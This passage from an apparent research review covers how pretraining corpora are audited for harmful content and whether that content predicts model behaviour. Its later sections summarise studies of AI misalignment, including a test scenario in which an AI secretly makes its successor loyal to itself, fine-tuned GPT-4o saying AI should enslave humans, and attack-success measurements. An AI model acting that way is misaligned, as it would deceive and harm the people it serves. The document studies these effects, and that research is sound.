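Error rates must also come from documents like those in the corpus, so Mendu and colleagues' test results cannot be used to correct their own counts. Their test set had about 167 toxic pages out of 491, if no page counts under two harms. Given TTP's precision and recall, it wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the other pages. It flagged only 4.1 percent of Common Crawl, which is less than that false positive rate, so the formula gives a negative toxic rate. TTP presumably makes fewer mistakes on ordinary web pages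 than on a test set full of difficult ones, but how many fewer is unknown. If its specificity on random pages were 99 percent, the corrected toxic rates would be 4.0 percent for Common Crawl, 1.4 percent for C4 and 3.7 percent for FineWeb. At 98 percent, they would be 2.7, 0.1 and 2.5 percent.

Pinterest avoids this by drawing its validation items from the same random sample that it uses for the estimate. It also uses a risk score to sample suspicious posts more often, then gives them less weight, so a post with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much. An auditor could sample documents the same way, which would yield more harmful examples without inflating the estimate of how common they are.

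Even a good classifier may not give a usable count of a very rare category. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, warns that when about one case in a thousand is real, a corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. The researchers therefore applied the correction only within a small group of reports where such mentions were about a thousand times more common. An auditor can similarly use a search to narrow a corpus, but the count then excludes anything the search missed.

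### Checking what a classifier has flagged

Another safeguard is to recheck a sample of the flagged documents. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, scored documents in Dolma 3 from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) with a classifier called SafeLM. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore 975 documents that SafeLM had scored 5. Claude confirmed only 2.7 percent as severe and rated 61 percent as benign. Claude may also have made mistakes, but the typical false positives included domain registration records, chemical safety sheets and source code. Counting every document with a score of 5 as severe would have overstated the amount of severe material by a factor of about 37. The team rechecked only documents with scores of 3 or higher, so the test doesn't show how much harmful text SafeLM missed.

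*Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) uses several rounds of checking to estimate how much extremist text is in Dolma, the predecessor of Dolma 3. Four language models applied three definitions of extremism, one from the British government and two from researchers, to 200,000 random documents. Between 195 and 1,356 documents qualified, depending on the model and the definition. The choice of model usually affected the count more than the choice of definition. Under a definition based on hostility to an out-group, for example, Gemma 4 flagged 301 documents and Llama 3.3 flagged 1,356. GPT-4o mini then rechecked the flagged documents, which narrowed the range to between 150 and 286.

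Finally, Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, read 30 of the documents that Gemma 4 had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed. Ten were extremist and six were hate speech without an extremist narrative. Four were news reports, and another four discussed politics outside Europe and North America, which she could not judge without more context. Since about half of the 30 were extremist or hateful, the researchers estimate that at least 100 of the 200,000 documents were too, or one in 2,000. Dolma has about 5 billion documents excluding program code, so that rate would mean 2.5 million such documents, but the researchers claim only hundreds of thousands to allow for error.

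The figure is a lower bound because nobody rechecked the documents that the models had passed. The reading is the weakest part of the estimate because it covered only 30 documents. Sixteen out of 30 is 53 percent, with a 95 percent margin of about 18 points either way.

Published rates for similar-sounding harms differ widely. An earlier study found hate speech on 2 to 6 percent of Common Crawl pages, as cited in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025). Mendu and colleagues' figure for toxic hate and violence is 0.2 percent, and the estimate for Dolma is 0.05 percent. The corpora differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the definitions and methods, so rates from different audits are a poor basis for ranking corpora.

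### What different filters remove

Developers also use classifiers to remove documents. Anthropic, for example, has experimented with scoring every pre-training document for harmfulness and deleting those that score above an adjustable threshold. But EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* notes that model providers that report filtering for safety do not describe their methods or say how much they remove.

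In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared seven filters on five Common Crawl samples, each containing about 100,000 English documents. Two of the filters were word lists, three were toxicity classifiers, and two were quality filters that keep pages resembling Wikipedia or pages popular on Reddit. The researchers found mentions of people with entries in the Wikidata database and measured how many of these mentions each filter removed.

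The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed between 0.1 and 4.2 percent of the mentions in any group, but they often flagged different text. A developer's choice of filter therefore partly determines which harms are removed. Only 36 percent of the sentences flagged by a classifier used for Dolma were also flagged by profanity-check, which was used for The Pile. One word list matched mainly sexual terms. The other targeted racism and misogyny, but its five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white".

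All five of these filters removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men overall. The sexual word list deleted 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries or minorities, it deleted 3.0 percent of the mentions of women and 1.6 percent of those of men. Among Western women, the occupation removed most often was pornographic actor, so some of the difference comes from deleting pornography. The study covers people who are written about, and only those notable enough for Wikidata, so it doesn't show whose own writing the filters remove.

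The quality filters were poor at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia filter discarded 15 percent of sentences but kept at least 90 percent of those the other filters had flagged. The stricter filter discarded 45 percent and still kept 69 percent of the flagged sentences.

### The early audits of C4 and LAION

C4's creators at Google deleted every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge and colleagues, 2021) found that this removed 42 percent of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled as African American English, but only 6 percent of those it labelled as white-aligned English. It also removed many pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) cites this problem in warning that deleting words such as "sex" or "gay" can exclude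 communities that use them to discuss sexual health. C4 remained in use, including as a source for Dolma, and developers can choose between filtered and unfiltered versions.

LAION, a German non-profit, publishes datasets of links to web images with their captions. In 2021, Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe audited its set of 400 million images and found pornography, depictions of rape, and racist and misogynistic stereotypes. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a later set of more than 5 billion. At less than one in a million, such images are far too rare to find by ordinary sampling. Thiel relied largely on matching images against digital fingerprints of known abuse material. LAION took the dataset offline that month and published a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236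 links removed, but this did not change models already trained on the original.

### Other languages

Mendu and colleagues studied only English, and there is no reason to expect a classifier to have the same error rates in other languages. An auditor needs a separate labelled sample for each language, and reviewers who know both the language and the country.

Searching is easier to extend. Altemir Marinas and colleagues indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2. Auditors still have to supply the lists of suspicious terms, but each search takes under two seconds.

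To find pollution in Chinese corpora, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, build a new token list from a small sample of the corpus and look through it for tokens that come from polluted pages. The software that builds the list repeatedly merges strings that often occur together, so a common spam phrase may become a single token. This method requires no word list, but it can only reveal phrases that are frequent in the sample. In 11 open corpora and six Chinese snapshots of Common Crawl from 2021 to 2026, the researchers found that pollution was widespread, varied between corpora and changed over time.

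### The people who read the text

Every audit stage that improves the count, from labelling to rechecking, requires people to read harmful material. Kirk and colleagues warn that repeated exposure can cause vicarious trauma, particularly in annotators, who have to examine the text closely. They recommend explaining the risks beforehand, checking in regularly, limiting how much each person reads and providing psychological support. Programmers can often use dummy text until the software works. Masking offensive words may also help, but can make the text impossible to label.

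The choice of annotators also affects the labels. Kirk and colleagues cite a study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black language as less toxic. An auditor who measures a classifier against human labels should therefore report who the annotators were.

### Risk ratings in GPT-NL

An audit can also inform how often a model trains on each source. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes how a publicly funded Dutch project does this. The project's public corpus includes 36 billion Dutch tokens from sources such as council documents, court rulings and historical archives.

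The team first runs a sample of each source through its language and quality filters, then reads examples with scores near the cut-offs. These examples show the worst text that would get through and whether a filter is rejecting text it should keep, such as Dutch dialects. The team then adjusts the cut-offs for that source and processes all of it, removing personal data, harmful language and duplicates. They checked 100 documents and found no personal data that the software had missed, but with a sample that small, up to 3 percent of documents could still contain some.

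The team then assesses the risk of each source, considering harmful language, personal information and poor quality. They can reject the source or give it a risk level, which they publish with the data. They generally repeat higher-risk sources less often in training, although they give no formula for this.

The Dutch archives contain a lot of harmful content, but the team kept them for their historical and cultural value. Four archive collections hold 1.7 billion tokens, or 4.7 percent of the public Dutch text. If the team repeated all the other Dutch sources three times and used these archives once, the archives' share would fall to 1.6 percent, but the model would still train on every harmful passage left in them.

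## Testing whether corpus content predicts model behaviour

Researchers test the link between a corpus and a model's behaviour in two ways. In a correlation test, they measure a feature of the corpus and the matching behaviour of a model trained on it, across many topics or groups, and check whether the two rise and fall together. For example, they might count how often women appear alongside each of 200 occupations in the corpus, then count how often the model describes someone in each occupation as a woman. In an intervention test, they change the corpus, train a model on the new version and compare it with a model trained on the original.

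A correlation test takes little compute because it needs only an open corpus and a finished model. But the correlation may come from another property of the text that tends to occur with the one the researchers counted. An intervention can establish the cause if nothing else differs between the two training runs, but it takes much more compute. In one of the studies below, training each model took about 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours.

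With either test, a result for a base model may not hold after post-training turns that model into an assistant.

### Counting words that occur together

Many studies of stereotypes start by counting how often two words occur near each other. Raw counts can mislead because common words occur near everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing the actual number of co-occurrences with the number that chance would produce:

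PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Here P(x) is the share of text windows (stretches of a fixed length) that contain the word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both words. A PMI of 0 means that the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and each additional point doubles that frequency relative to chance.

Suppose that "nurse" occurs in 1,000 of 1,000,000 windows and "she" occurs in 50,000. If the words were unrelated, about 50 windows would contain both. If 150 do, three times as many, the PMI is log₂(3) = 1.58. Suppose also that "he" occurs in 100,000 windows, 60 of which contain "nurse". About 100 would be expected by chance, so the PMI is log₂(0.6) = −0.74. The scores differ by 2.32, which means "nurse" is five times as strongly associated with "she" as with "he". The raw counts of 150 and 60 give a ratio of only 2.5 because they do not account for "he"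 being twice as common overall.

PMI is unreliable for rare words. If "nurse" occurred in only 20 windows, and we would expect one of them to contain "she" by chance, one more would raise the PMI from 0 to 1. PMI also doesn't account for what a sentence means. A complaint that people always assume nurses are women strengthens the association as much as a sentence that makes the assumption.

### Stereotypes in sentence probabilities

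*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such associations predict stereotypes in two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia. It used two published sets of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs) and StereoSet (2,106). One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype (for example, that the people of Italy are lazy) and the other reverses it (that they are diligent). The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length. A score of 50 means no overall preference.

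To measure the associations in OLMo 2's corpus, the team counted words in 280 randomly chosen files from the DCLM part of its training mix. For Pythia, they used the text from the first 10,000 training steps, about 21 billion tokens. Two words counted as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. For each sentence pair, the team subtracted one PMI from the other, for example the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy". Their formula divides by the number of words rather than the number of windows, so two unrelated words typically score about 6.3 instead of 0, but the subtraction cancels this out.

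Models tend to give low probabilities to rare words, which could create a correlation unrelated to stereotypes. The researchers therefore controlled for the frequency of the words shared by both sentences, the sum and the difference of the frequencies of the words that differ, and the difference in sentence length. They ranked the sentence pairs on every measure and used the controls to predict each pair's rank for corpus association and for model bias. They then correlated the errors in the two sets of predictions to measure the relationship that the controls do not explain.

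The untrained models showed no positive correlation. From step 2,000 onward, the correlation was positive and statistically significant in both models and on both sets of pairs. Step 2,000 is 1.4 percent of the way through Pythia's pre-training and about 0.1 percent through OLMo 2's. In OLMo 2, the correlation rose sharply at first and then remained fairly stable, and post-training largely preserved it. The correlation was also positive for most of the individual types of bias, so no single type was responsible.

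A statistically significant correlation can still be weak. With 1,677 pairs, a correlation of about 0.05 would be significant but would explain only 0.25% of the variation. The finding is good evidence that word associations carry some information about a model's preferences, but it doesn't mean an auditor can use them to predict the model's preference in a particular case.

The bias scores also rose early. In a separate run covering the start of OLMo 2's training, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46 to 58 percent in 20,000 steps, while the model's general language ability was also improving. Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model learns stereotypes as part of learning which words go together, which it must do to write fluently. The timing fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, since many other things a model learns would also improve quickly and then level off.

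To see what post-training changes inside a model, the team added random noise to the representation of each sentence's subject, such as "Italy", in models from three families with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. This weakened the stereotyped preference. They then restored the original values one position at a time to find which positions brought the preference back. These positions were very similar before and after post-training. Values copied from a base model into its post-trained version restored the preference about as well as the post-trained model's own values did.

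The strength of the preference changed only modestly and in both directions. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14 percent in OLMo 2 and fell by 9 percent in Llama 3.2.

These results all concern the probabilities that models give to ready-made sentences. The team also tried BBQ, a test in which models answer multiple-choice questions about people. But the smaller OLMo 2 models strongly preferred particular answer letters regardless of the question, which made their bias scores unreliable.

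### What models write about occupations

In *How Far Can Bias Go*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) examined text that models wrote. For each of 220 occupations, they used Elazar and colleagues' search tool to retrieve a sample of 100,000 Dolma documents that mention it. They then looked for sentences that contained both the occupation and a male or female word. Only 28 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male words.

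The researchers next gave 23 prompts about each occupation to OLMo 7B, a base model trained on Dolma, and to two post-trained versions of it, collecting more than 3 million responses. They labelled a response male or female if all its gendered words were of that gender, and discarded the rest.

Across occupations, the base model's responses correlated strongly with the corpus but were even more skewed, with women's share averaging 8.5 percentage points lower. Researchers call this amplification. Some of it may come from discarding mixed responses, which tends to exaggerate a majority. If every text had two gendered words, each independently male 70 percent of the time, then 49 percent of texts would be all male and 9 percent all female, so men would account for 84 percent of the texts that remained. The words in a real text are not independent, so the true distortion would be smaller.

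Post-training reversed the skew. In the version fine-tuned on example conversations, women's share was 10.5 points higher than in the corpus. In OLMo 7B Instruct, which was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it was 27.1 points higher. For architecture and engineering, the figures imply that women's share rose from about 19 percent in the corpus to about 70 percent in the Instruct model. An auditor who predicted from the corpus that the assistant would write about too few women engineers would have been wrong. Some of the change may come from the prompts, since the base model completed unfinished sentences and the other two answered requests.

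The fine-tuning data may explain part of the reversal. Its gendered text was 61 percent male and 39 percent female, which is more balanced than Dolma's. An auditor trying to predict an assistant's behaviour would therefore also want to inspect the post-training data.

Some of the corpus's pattern remained in the Instruct model, where women's share rose by 52 points for life and social scientists but by only 7 points for installation and repair workers. These results are compatible with those of Yahia and colleagues, because post-training can change what a model usually writes without removing the associations it learned earlier.

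### Stereotyped associations and unequal treatment

Even if we can accurately predict a model's associations, we may not be able to predict how well it serves different groups of people. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) compared the two in 13 older models that fill in missing words. It used three measures of how strongly a model associates occupations with "he" or "she", and two of whether the model's guesses match men's word choices better than women's.

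The researchers found no consistent relationship. On one measure, RoBERTa-base had some of the strongest gender associations, but its performance for men and women was nearly equal. DistilBERT had much weaker associations on the same measure but one of the largest performance gaps.

A thought experiment helps explain this. Suppose that southerners in some country use the word "northern" as an insult, while northerners never use it. A program that learns to classify texts as positive or negative will associate "northern" with negative texts. Removing that association won't help it classify what northerners write, because they don't use the word, and will make it worse at classifying what southerners write. Association and treatment are connected only if people use the words that describe their own group more often than others do, or differently. Cabello and colleagues cite several studies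 that found the reverse, including one in which Democrats mentioned Trump on Twitter more often than Republicans did.

With only 13 models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship. The objection also doesn't apply when the harm is in the text a model produces. A model that always describes nurses as women spreads a stereotype even if it works equally well for everyone. But an auditor who finds such an association in a corpus shouldn't conclude that the model will work less well for women.

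### How often a fact occurs

Researchers have also applied the correlation test to knowledge. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a family of models with 154 saved versions of each, along with the exact order of the training data. With these, the team could count how often the names relevant to a trivia question had appeared in training by any given point and compare that count with the model's accuracy.

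In models with at least 2.8 billion weights, accuracy began to correlate with frequency after 65,000 steps, about 45 percent of the way through training. The correlation was largely absent in smaller models, which got few answers right however often the names occurred. An auditor using such counts to estimate what a model will know therefore has to account for the model's size, because a larger model may learn facts that a smaller one fails to learn from the same corpus.

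### Changing pronouns and removing toxic sentences

Biderman and colleagues also ran an early intervention test. They returned four Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the last 7 percent of training (21 billion tokens). They used the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For one model, they also repeated the last 21 percent in this way. The pronouns were the only difference between the original and modified text, whereas two ordinary corpora differ in many ways.

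The change reduced gender stereotyping in every model on both CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias, which tests how a model matches pronouns with occupations. On WinoBias, the largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. The models became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The experiment confirms that pronouns in the corpus affect a model's associations, but the change was far more drastic than any filter would make. The team also made the change at the end of training and did not test whether the effect survived post-training.

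*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) repeats several earlier experiments of this kind with small models that fill in missing words. The models train on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. One run takes about 30 chip-hours, compared with more than 500 for BERT, the older model they stand in for, so the researchers could include control runs that studies of larger models often lack.

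In one experiment, researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which made the corpus 59 percent longer. Stereotyping fell clearly, but it fell only slightly in a control run where they instead added copies of the same number of random sentences. The result was similar when they repeated the gender-swapped run with four different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting weights and other random choices in training.

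They also tested the effect of toxic text, which made up about 3.4 percent of the sentences. Deleting it significantly reduced stereotyping and slightly reduced language ability. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences caused a similar loss of ability but a smaller fall in stereotyping, so the toxicity itself was at least partly responsible for it. When the team had a language model rewrite the toxic sentences instead of deleting them, stereotyping fell surprisingly little. The team suggests the rewriting may have introduced the language model's own biases.

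### Ordinary changes to the data

Developers routinely choose data sources and filters but seldom rewrite pronouns. Yahia and colleagues measured how such choices affect bias by comparing 25 models with about a billion weights each, all trained the same way on different mixtures of data. They also compared ten smaller Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. The table gives the range of bias scores, with the standard deviation in brackets.

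| Models compared | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 25 with different data | 52.0–59.8% (1.8) | 59.4–63.7% (1.1) |
| 10 with different seeds | 48.8–52.8% (1.2) | 56.6–59.5% (0.8) |

Changing the data moved the scores only about 1.4 times as much as changing the seed, measured by standard deviation. Some of the variation between data mixtures is probably also due to chance.

The effects of individual data choices were also hard to predict. Removing Reddit from Dolma brought the gender scores closer to 50 percent on both tests, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the 10 percent of documents that a quality classifier rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the 1.9-point drop could easily be noise.

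An audit that compares two typical web corpora is therefore unlikely to reveal which will produce the more biased model overall. Word associations may be more useful within a single corpus, for identifying which stereotypes to test.

### Adding documents about AI

Corpora contain a lot of writing about AI, including science fiction and research on how AI systems might deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text influences the choices a model makes as an AI assistant. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens plus any added documents.

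The first model's data was unfiltered. For the second, the team used a blocklist to remove most text about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. This removed 9.3 percent of the main corpus, which they replaced with repeated documents from the rest. The third and fourth models had the unfiltered data plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and stories. AI systems misbehaved in high-stakes situations in the third model's synthetic documents and behaved well in similar situations in the fourth's.

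The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which a model chose the action its developers would not want. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote some of the questions from articles and the rest from textbooks. The synthetic documents described situations like those in the article questions, and the textbook questions tested whether the effect extended beyond such situations.

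| Training data of the base model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45 to 9 percent is large, and the similar fall on the textbook questions shows that the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. But both question sets have the same format and similar themes, so the effect may not extend to very different situations.

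Random guessing would give 50 percent, so a score as high as 45 percent may mean that the model had little preference either way. It isn't good evidence that ordinary web text makes models malicious. The filtered model's lower score suggests that text about AI had some effect, but the blocklist also removed neutral and positive discussion of AI, so the result can't establish that the negative portrayals were responsible.

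In the direct test of negative portrayals, adding about 2,800 documents about misbehaving AI for every article question raised the model's score by only 6 points on those questions and did not raise it on the textbook questions. An auditor who counted such documents would have predicted the model's score poorly.

### How much survived post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model scored 34 percent on the article questions and the model with documents about well-behaved AI scored 9 percent. This gap of 25 points was down from 36 before post-training.

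Post-training reversed the result for the documents about misbehaving AI, and the model trained on them now scored lower than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues cite a possible explanation from another experiment, in which more toxic text in pre-training made toxicity easier to remove afterwards. The order of training also mattered, because some other ways of adding the documents later in training did cause a lasting increase in misalignment.

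Timing also affected how many documents the team needed. When they added documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1 percent of base-model training, they used about a tenth as many tokens, and the post-trained model scored 15.2 percent, close to the 13.2 percent for a model that had them throughout. When a model trains on a document can therefore matter as much as how many similar documents there are, and an auditor who only counts documents could miss this.

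The added documents somewhat reduced general ability. After post-training, the unfiltered model averaged 49 percent on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills, while models with the added documents averaged between 45 and 47 percent. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell from 66 to 55 percent when the documents were present throughout training. The team had the budget for only one run of each model, so chance may account for some of these differences and for the 6-point rise in misalignment.

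The benefits might not extend to current assistants. The models were small, the questions had only two answers, and the post-training did not include the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that leading laboratories now use. The post-training safety data also dealt mainly with harmful requests rather than deception or power-seeking, and *Alignment Pretraining* doesn't rule out that more targeted data would have closed more of the gap.

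*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) offers a hypothesis about why an early tendency might survive better post-training. A model that had learned to play a genuinely well-behaved assistant and one that had learned to play a deceptive one could respond identically during post-training, leaving nothing to correct.

In the tests by Tice and colleagues, the documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more broadly. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied this effect in an artificial setting where the researchers controlled all the training data. They varied the share of misaligned examples in pre-training, trained the models to behave well, and then fine-tuned them to misbehave on a single task.

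For easy tasks, the pre-training share had little effect on how widely the misbehaviour spread. For a hard task, a larger share raised the ratio of spread in other areas to change on the task itself from about 0.20 to 0.37. The corpus therefore affected how the model responded to later training, an effect that tests of the base model alone could have missed.

### Removing harmful text

Developers are most likely to respond to an audit by filtering the corpus. If harmful documents in the corpus predict harmful behaviour, removing them should make the model safer.

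The evidence that corpus content predicts model behaviour is strongest for specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI filtered pre-training data to give open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering through further training. Tice and colleagues cite that work as evidence that rigorous filtering can leave a model ignorant of chosen technical topics. This is a favourable case for prediction because a model is unlikely to reproduce an obscure technical detail that was absent from its training data.

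Filtering does not necessarily reduce general ability much, at least when the removed topic is unrelated to the tests. When Tice and colleagues removed text about AI, the post-trained model's average score fell from 49 to 48 percent.

The results are different for a model's tendency to produce harmful responses. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared models trained on several versions of a corpus. It fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a harmless set of school mathematics problems, to see whether the model's safety would survive ordinary further training, and then measured how often attacks on the model succeeded.

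Training on only the safe part of the corpus made attacks more successful. Adding back the unsafe text, rewritten to put it in a safe and sensitive context, made attacks substantially less successful. Rewriting could not cover the most toxic documents, so the researchers also added examples of refusals, which strengthened the protection.

One possible reason is that a model trained without harmful text is worse at recognising it. Tice and colleagues make a similar point about their documents, many of which describe an AI that considers misbehaving and decides against it. The filtered training data contained few examples of that decision.

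*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that a model can combine what it learns from entirely safe text into unsafe behaviour. As a remedy, it proposes inserting short reflections on safety throughout the corpus.

### Which risks have passed both tests

Corpus content has passed both tests as a proxy for stereotyped associations in models. The associations correlate with word patterns in the corpus, and changing the corpus changes them. The evidence is good for base models but weaker for assistants, whose usual output can be skewed in the opposite direction. It doesn't extend to unequal performance for different groups, which seems to be a separate problem.

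The correlation and filtering tests also both support a link between corpus content and a model's knowledge, but the correlation result concerns trivia and the filtering result concerns specialised technical topics. It is reasonable to expect the same relationship for dangerous knowledge, though testing this directly would mean comparing how often each of many dangerous facts occurs in a corpus with how well a model knows it.

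The evidence that corpus content predicts misaligned choices by AI assistants comes only from experiments that changed the training data, mainly by adding good examples. It is therefore more useful to a developer deciding what to add than to an auditor trying to predict risk from an existing corpus. Corpus content failed to predict compliance with harmful requests in the *Safety Pretraining* experiments, where the model trained on the cleanest data was easier to attack.

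## Cases where corpus content misleads about the model

Alarming text in a corpus doesn't always make a model worse, and harmless-looking data can still produce unwanted behaviour. The main evidence that toxic text can help a model comes from pre-training. Nearly all the evidence about harmless-looking data comes from fine-tuning on small, uniform datasets, so it applies less directly to a web corpus.

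### Adding toxic text to pre-training

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pre-trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on C4 and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 percent in five-point steps, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models with different random seeds at each step.

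The base models behaved as expected from the proxy argument. Those trained on more 4chan text, up to a share of 20 percent, wrote more toxic text and were better at recognising toxic statements. General ability, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, hardly changed. Models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2 percent with no 4chan text and 32.8 percent with a share of 20 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so these models were too weak for their scores to be very informative.

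The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic. Their main method was steering, which alters a model's internal representations as it generates text. For each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text, they trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic statements from the head's output. They then shifted the output of the 30 heads whose classifiers worked best away from toxicity. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful text, fine-tuning on example answers, and DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

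The table gives toxicity scores from Perspective API, on a scale from 0 to 100, for text written in response to two sets of 3,000 prompts.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, no 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
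| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Before treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it, but it was less toxic after every treatment. An auditor who ranked the two corpora by toxicity would have ranked the base models correctly and the treated models wrongly. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10 percent of the training data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below that of the model without 4chan text.

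Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained with 4chan text. A fairer comparison is between strong steering of the model trained without 4chan text and medium steering of the model trained with it, because the two then predicted text about equally well. In that comparison, the model trained with 4chan text was still less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

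The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 46 percent of 200 harmful requests against the model trained without 4chan text and 38.5 percent against the model trained with it. This difference could be due to chance, given so few requests.

Li and colleagues explain their results by how models store concepts. A model represents more concepts than its representations have dimensions, so the directions that encode different concepts have to overlap. The researchers define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

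E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j other than i

Here v(i) is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. If toxic text is rare in the corpus, the direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with the directions for unrelated concepts, in which case steering against it will damage those concepts too. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare feature fell as the researchers added examples of it. The evidence for Olmo-1B is less direct. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with the most 4chan text, and more heads had very high accuracy.

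These models were small, and the Olmo 3 mix is about 230 times larger than the largest of these corpora. Models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall. Since 4chan has a recognisable style, the models might have learned to distinguish the forum from the rest of the web, which would help less with toxicity spread across ordinary pages. The experiment covered only toxicity, so it does not support keeping weapons instructions in a corpus. Li and colleagues recommend that developers find the right amount of toxic text by experiment.

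### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known demonstration of emergent misalignment, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. They then asked the model eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model classified 20 percent of the answers as misaligned. These included claims that AI should enslave humans and praise for Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50 percent of the time.

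An auditor could have found the flaws with a security scanner, but nothing in the code is about enslaving humans. Counting the flaws wouldn't have been enough to predict the broad misalignment either, because the effect depended on the requests. The misalignment did not appear when the researchers paired the same code with requests that explicitly asked for insecure code, for example for teaching, or when they used secure code. They suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind an answer as well as from its content.

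The effect was also nearly absent in weaker models, and Betley and colleagues cite work in which it appeared only when at least 75 percent of the fine-tuning examples were insecure. Insecure code makes up a far smaller share of a web corpus, although a threshold from fine-tuning may not apply to pre-training. Fine-tuning a base model on insecure code also made it misaligned, so the effect does not require earlier post-training.

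Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early would help. Betley and colleagues found that misalignment in an open model kept growing as the model improved at the coding task, and they doubted that stopping early would be a simple fix. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), however, models mastered the task before they became misaligned. A lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment in GPT-4o and preserved 97.7 percent of its performance on the task.

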